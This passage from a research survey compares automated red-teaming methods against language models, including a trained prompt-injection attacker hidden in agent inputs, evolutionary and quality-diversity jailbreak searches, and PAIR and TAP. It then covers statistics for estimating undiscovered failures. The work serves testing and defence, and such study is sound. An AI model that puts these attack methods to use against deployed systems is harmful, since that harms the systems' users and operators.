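*Learning to Inject* (2026) provides the most closely matched comparison between a quality-diversity search and a trained attacker. Its method, AutoInject, uses reinforcement learning to train a model that hides instructions in the material an AI agent reads. The researchers compared it with their own version of an evolutionary search by Nasr and colleagues, which follows MAP-Elites. Both methods wrote prompts with Qwen2-1.5B, used scores from GPT-4o mini and were limited to 260 queries. On a set of banking tasks with GPT-5-nano as the target, AutoInject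 succeeded 36.6% of the time and the evolutionary search 13.9%.

Using the same small model for both methods probably favoured AutoInject, because evolutionary search needs a mutator that can already write good variations, while reinforcement learning can improve a weak one. Nasr and colleagues had used the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and 800 queries. Neither method could see the target's responses, which a capable mutator could also have used. The result suggests that training works well with a small model and a small budget, but not that it would still beat evolutionary search if the mutator were strong.

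The comparison also involves more than success. According to *AutoPI*, most earlier methods for this kind of attack aim for success and few queries without treating diversity as a separate goal. *AutoPI* also reports that Google's red-teaming system for Gemini 4 rewards new manipulation techniques, but Google has published no coverage figures. In a broader review, Xu and colleagues found that 20 of 28 earlier studies judged attacks by success rate alone.

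### Hidden costs

A success rate per goal usually leaves out the work done before the first goal. A trained attacker can write a prompt with a single call, but only after many calls during training. In each of Tava's first three training runs, the attacker sent the target 36,864 prompts. With the same number, PAIR could pursue about 410 goals at its limit of 90 calls per goal. Training is therefore worthwhile only if the tester has many goals or can reuse the attacker, and a new version of the target may require more training.

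AutoDAN-Turbo also needs training before use. Dang and colleagues used a version that others had already trained, so their running time of 13.5 hours, compared with 1.45 hours for RainbowPlus, doesn't include training.

Human work is harder to count. People wrote GPTFuzzer's starting prompts, PAIR's instructions, and Rainbow Teaming's categories and examples for each attack style. A tester who moves to a new kind of application may have to do much of this work again.

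Wen and colleagues collected 16 known ways to rewrite a request, many from published attacks, and tried up to ten per goal in random order, without any search. This succeeded on 61% of HarmBench goals across eight targets, compared with 55% for TAP with the same number of target calls. On AdvBench, TAP did better, 71% to 64%. When a search method comes with a list of good techniques, some of its success is due to the list.

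Judge calls also add up, especially when the judge compares responses in pairs, as in Rainbow Teaming. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends reporting calls to the target, the prompt writer and the judge separately, including failed calls and retries. It also recommends trying the unmodified request as many times as the attack, and recording the result for each goal. Readers can then see which goals needed an attack.

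A comparison of all three families would also have to count target calls made during training toward the budget. Researchers could give each method the same total number of target calls for a list of goals and plot the results as the total grows. An attacker that needs training would start behind, and the plot would show whether and when it caught up.

### The families side by side

The table separates attacker models that only follow instructions from those that receive training, because their costs and typical problems differ.

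| Family | Success | Diversity | Typical narrowing | Main costs | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithms | GPTFuzzer about equal to PAIR on average, but weak on the hardest targets | Usually low unless the search protects it | Relatives of one prompt fill the population | Many target calls, and often starting prompts written by people | Weak, with few comparisons on equal budgets |
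| Quality-diversity search | High on small, older models, and ahead of PAIR in one test | Best documented, but limited to the chosen categories | Near-copies fill different cells | Thousands of target and judge calls, and a hand-made grid | Moderate for variety, weak for success against other families |
| Instructed attacker models | 40% to 51% on HarmBench with 30 target calls | Depends on restarts and on the instructions | The attacker repeats one approach to a goal | Few target calls, but up to about 100 other calls per goal | Moderate within the family, weak against others |
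| Trained attacker models | Often very high on the training target, and ahead of quality-diversity search in one matched test | Low by default, higher with suitable rewards | Mode collapse | Costly training, then cheap prompts | Good for mode collapse, weak for success against other families |

Methods that combine families don't fit neatly into one row. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, for example, trains attackers on an archive, and they covered more of its grid than other trained attackers did.

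### Which family for which purpose?

A tester who needs only one failure should start with what takes the least effort: repeating the plain request and trying a list of known techniques. If these fail, an instructed attacker such as PAIR or TAP is a sensible next step. It needs no training or archive, adapts to the target's replies and stops at the first success. TAP usually succeeds more often than PAIR but makes far more calls to other models. Setting up a grid of 100 cells would waste most of the budget on failures the tester doesn't need.

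Quality-diversity search is the best choice for mapping many kinds of failure. *EvoFlint* (2026), which applies it to conversations of several turns, argues that red teaming should produce "*maps*, not *attacks*". In its tests, the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 35.8%, but was 0% for chemical and biological risks and 9% for illegal activity. A developer who saw only the average would miss that most successes were in other categories. These figures depend on a single judge and a limited budget, so a rate of 0% doesn't mean that the model is safe in that category.

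A full map can still contain little variety. *T-MAP* (2026), a study of AI agents that use tools, points out that an attacker could fill most of a map by applying different styles to the same sequence of tool calls. Testers should therefore compare both what the target did in each cell and how the prompts were worded.

For training data, a tester needs many prompts that succeed in different ways. Samvelyan and colleagues used Rainbow Teaming to make 15 archives, containing 1,500 prompts in total, to attack Llama 2-chat 7B. They trained the model to refuse the prompts in 12 of the archives and tested it on the other three. The success rate on those three, scored using GPT-4, fell from 92% to 0.3%. The model's scores on general knowledge and school mathematics each fell by less than one percentage point.

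The 0.3% success rate overstates the retrained model's safety, because the search had optimised the test prompts against the old version. When the team ran Rainbow Teaming again on the retrained model, 39% of the new prompts succeeded. That is far below the 92% before retraining, but it shows that the search could find weaknesses the first archives had missed.

A trained attacker may be a better source if the developer wants a continuing supply of prompts. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* notes that Rainbow Teaming and Ruby Teaming search for individual prompts and don't train a model that can generate more. But the attacker needs a reward for using different strategies to avoid mode collapse. In the defence tests by He and colleagues, training on attacks from an attacker with this reward gave the best protection, although that attacker had also collected more attacks. No one appears to have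 compared equal amounts of training data from an archive and a trained attacker, so a developer who can use both should test the retrained model with new searches of each kind.

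## What does it mean when a search stops finding new failures?

A *discovery curve* plots the number of different kinds of failure found against the number of tests. If 500 requests to the car assistant reveal 12 kinds of failure and the next 500 reveal no others, the curve has gone flat. This may mean that few failures remain, that the search is stuck (for example, on a plateau where its score gives no direction), or that the tester's categories cannot register new kinds of failure.

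A curve can also look flat while it is still rising. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes that the number of recurring kinds of error found in one area of use grows at most logarithmically with the number of failures observed. If each tenfold increase in failures adds five kinds, a tester who has found 10 kinds after 100 failures will have found 15 after 1,000 and 20 after 10,000. The last 5,000 of those failures will have added only one or two kinds, but the next 90,000 will add five more. This is a postulate, and published lists of errors can't confirm it because they give only final counts. A red team that keeps its logs could check it without new queries by counting how many kinds appear in smaller samples of its failures.

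### Telling the explanations apart

| Test | If few failures remain | If the search is stuck | If the categories are too coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the same method with new prompts | Mostly the same kinds | Some different kinds | Mostly the same kinds |
| Try a different method | Mostly the same kinds | Some different kinds | Mostly the same kinds |
| Sort the known failures into new categories | Few new groups | Few new groups | Several new groups |

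In software testing, many fuzzers keep an input only if it runs new code. *Novelty Not Found* (2025) describes a side effect called *input shadowing*, in which the fuzzer discards an input that runs only familiar code, even if a small change to it would have triggered a bug. Schiller (2026) reports that periodically restarting the fuzzer improves both exploration and bug discovery. A quality-diversity archive may have a similar problem, since it discards any prompt that scores lower than the one already in its cell.

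If several restarts find the same failures, the method may be unable to find others. A mutator that refuses to write about a topic will leave it out of every run, so the tester also needs a method with a different mutator.

The overlap between the failures that two methods find gives a rough estimate of how many failures both have missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals on two occasions, multiplying the sizes of the two catches, and dividing by the number of animals caught both times. In the comparison by Vogel and colleagues, one version of the app-testing tool found 141 crashes, the other found 119, and 90 were the same. The same calculation gives 141 × 119 / 90, or about 186 crashes in total, of which the two versions together found 170. The true total is probably higher, because the versions were closely related and a crash that is easy for one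 to find is usually easy for the other.

To test the third explanation, several people could read a sample of failures without seeing their labels and sort them into new categories. If the "role play" category turns out to contain four unrelated weaknesses, the old curve was flat partly because of its labels. The flat coverage scores that He and colleagues reported for older attackers may have had a similar cause. In ordinary software, code coverage can likewise stop rising while a fuzzer still finds bugs, because some bugs depend on the order in which lines run and not just on which lines run.

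### Counting the kinds seen only once

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compares each software test to an animal caught in a survey, and each kind of program behaviour to a species. He then applies to fuzzing the methods ecologists have long used to estimate how many species a survey missed. His main assumption is that the rare kinds of behaviour already found contain almost all the available information about the kinds still missing.

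The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next test will show a new kind is

*s* / *n*,

where *s* is the number of kinds seen exactly once and *n* is the number of tests. If 2,000 prompts include 30 kinds of failure that appeared only once, the estimate is 30/2,000, or 1.5%. The tester can expect a new kind about once every 67 prompts.

This works because, if we put the 2,000 prompts in a random order, the last one reveals a new kind of failure only if no other prompt revealed the same kind. That is true of 30 of the prompts, so the last one has a 1.5% chance of revealing a new kind, and the next prompt should have about the same chance.

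The estimate doesn't show how many kinds remain. The missing 1.5% could consist of 150 kinds that each appear once in 10,000 prompts, or 1,500 kinds that are ten times rarer. The estimate also depends on the judge, because a false alarm can look like a new kind of failure. If 10 of the 30 were false alarms, the estimate should have been 1%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method from situations that have never appeared in the data to include those that have appeared too few times.

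Böhme illustrates the estimate with a week-long test of an image-processing library. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had run 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths through the code, 447 of them only once. The estimated chance that the next input would find a new path was therefore about seven in a million. After 24 hours, it was 0.8 in a million. The time since the last discovery, which fuzzers normally display, was a much worse guide. It fell from about 18 minutes at 12 hours to 31 seconds at 24 hours, although discoveries had become rarer.

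A related formula estimates the number of undiscovered paths as roughly *s*²/(2*d*), where *d* is the number of paths seen exactly twice. After 12 hours it gave about 1,430, which was probably too high, because the fuzzer found only 448 more paths by the end of the week. After 24 hours it gave 107, which was certainly too low, because the fuzzer found nearly 300 more after that. A tester who stopped after a day because the display showed 98% of paths covered would have missed those paths.

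### What guided search does to the estimate

The Good-Turing argument assumes that the prompts are independent draws from the same source, so their order doesn't matter. In a guided search, earlier results influence later prompts. Suppose a genetic algorithm builds on 20 of the 30 rare failures and produces one close copy of each. Only 10 kinds now appear exactly once, and the estimate falls from 1.5% to 0.5%, even though the copies provide no information about the kinds that haven't been found.

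*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimates designed for random testing substantially understate the risk when a fuzzer learns from its results. The fuzzer becomes more likely to find a particular error as it runs, but the estimate also counts tests from earlier in the run, when the error was harder to reach. An engineer who stopped when the estimate fell to the intended level of risk might have to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach that level.

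Liyanage, Lee and colleagues correct for this in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* by dividing a run's record into shorter stretches, during which the search changes less. They shuffle the tests within each stretch, estimate the discovery rate, and extend the trend. On four of five programs, the error in predicting future discovery rates was at least ten times smaller than with an older method. The correction might also work for logged attacks, but the study tested only fuzzers.

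The estimate can also be too high. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the 100th test enters an unexplored part of a program, and the number of code elements seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing that number by 100 tests gives an estimate of 10.21, but a probability can't exceed 1. The paper instead counts the tests that contain at least one such element. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. In the paper's experiments, the older estimate would have made testers waste seven times as much time before stopping. A red team that tests whole conversations should likewise count a conversation once, even if it reveals five new kinds of failure.

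Some researchers suggest waiting until the number of kinds seen once equals the number seen twice, because feedback should by then have little effect on what the search finds. Böhme's fuzzer had not reached this point after a day, when it had seen 95 kinds once and 42 twice. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues have published a plan for testing the rule, *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (2026), but no results yet.

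A simpler solution is to use guided search to find failures and a separate random sample to estimate what remains. The random sampling used by Sorokin and colleagues would work because it draws each prompt's features independently of earlier results. The estimate applies only to prompts that this generator can produce, just as Böhme's applies only to inputs his fuzzer can generate. A trained attacker with fixed weights also produces independent prompts, but if it has collapsed onto one attack, the estimate will be close to zero even if the target has many other weaknesses.

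### Checking the curve repeatedly

Even with independent tests, a tester who checks the estimate after every batch and stops when it looks low tends to stop when chance has pushed the estimate below the true value. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides an upper bound that stays valid however often the tester checks.

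The method works like a series of bets. Suppose someone starts with one unit of money and bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below 10%. Each test without a new failure multiplies the money by 1.05, and each new failure multiplies it by 0.55. As long as the chance is 10% or more, the bets at best break even on average, so the probability of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. Reaching 20 units is therefore good evidence that the chance has fallen below 10%, and it takes at least 62 tests. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times, because a bettor who starts while new failures are common loses almost everything.

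Li and colleagues tried the method on recorded sessions of coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 categories. They needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new category was below 10%. When a cheaper judge labelled most sessions and the method checked only some of its verdicts, they needed fewer trusted labels (896) but more sessions (8,943). The trusted labels also came from a language model, so the experiment didn't test human review.

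The bound still holds if testers choose some tasks more often than users would, but only if they know how much more often and the difference has a fixed limit. A tester who doubles the share of fraud prompts can correct for that, but a mutator's prompts are harder to correct for because nobody knows how likely a user is to write them. The bound also depends on what counts as a new kind of failure, and it gives a harmless mistake the same weight as a catastrophe.

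### A new search after retraining

Retraining changes the model, so a discovery curve from the old model no longer applies. In the retraining experiment by Samvelyan and colleagues described earlier, success on the held-out prompts fell to 0.3%, but a new search still reached 39%. Only one or two of the 300 held-out prompts still worked, depending on the judge, so a tester who kept using them might have concluded that few failures remained.

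Trying a different method might not have corrected this impression. PAIR's success rate on JailbreakBench fell from 14% to zero after the retraining, but because PAIR had rarely succeeded against the original model, its failure against the new one was weak evidence of safety. Samvelyan and colleagues tried only one round of searching and retraining, though they expect further rounds to make the model more resistant.

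### What can a clean result prove?

A test set that finds no failures can still rule out high failure rates. If a fraction *p* of prompts would cause a failure, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 520 prompts and a true rate of one in 1,000, the test finds no failures 59% of the time. The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a clean result is about 3/*n*, or roughly 0.57% for 520 prompts.

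Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. She compares two possibilities, a failure rate of *p* and a lower rate of *rp*. A clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

Λ = [(1 − *p*)/(1 − *rp*)]^*n*.

For 520 prompts and failure rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, Λ is 0.77. Someone who began with even odds between the two rates would still put the chance of the higher one at about 43%.

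The table shows how many independent tests a clean result needs, with *r* set to one half.

| Claim | Rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds of the higher rate fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this rate passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds of the higher rate fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |

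Kaur's main bound gives the lowest failure rate for which a clean result can be informative. If a tester can afford at most *N* tests and wants to reduce the odds to a fraction τ of their original value, the limit is approximately

*p*_min = −ln τ / (*N*(1 − *r*)).

With 100,000 tests and the aim of halving the odds, this rate is about one in 72,000. A clean result can't halve the odds of rarer failures, so a developer would need another kind of evidence for those.

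The bound assumes independent tests, but many test sets contain groups of prompts written from the same template. If each group has 25 prompts and the correlation within groups is 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The test prompts must also resemble those the model will receive in use. Otherwise, finding no failures puts no upper bound on the failure rate in use.

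An adaptive search counts as one test, however many prompts it sends, because each prompt depends on the last. But that test can be very informative. In Kaur's invented example, a search succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. The same reduction would take about 4,400 fixed prompts at a failure rate of one in 1,000. If the search also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, finding nothing would reduce the odds by only a third. Testers therefore need to try their search both on models known to have the weakness and on models known to be acceptable, because a high attack success rate alone doesn't show that a failed search is good evidence of safety.

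*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) uses *s*/*n* to estimate the risk to users. It counts a defect each time a user encounters it, so a defect on the sign-in screen weighs more than one in an obscure menu. On average, *s*/*n* is at least as high as the true chance that the next user will encounter an undiscovered defect. This bound requires independent reports of real encounters. Public bug lists don't qualify, because people usually report a defect once no matter how many users it affects.

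The bound holds only on average, so it is less protective than the title suggests. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 50 encounters, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true chance 7.7%. But the estimate was too low in 43% of samples, so a developer with only one sample could easily have underestimated the risk. The study used only simulated data.

Red-team prompts are not a random sample of what users write, so finding 30 rare failures in 2,000 adversarial prompts doesn't mean that 1.5% of users will meet a new failure. Ordinary use is also a poor guide to deliberate misuse, because a prompt that only one user in a million would write by chance can become common once an attacker finds and shares it.
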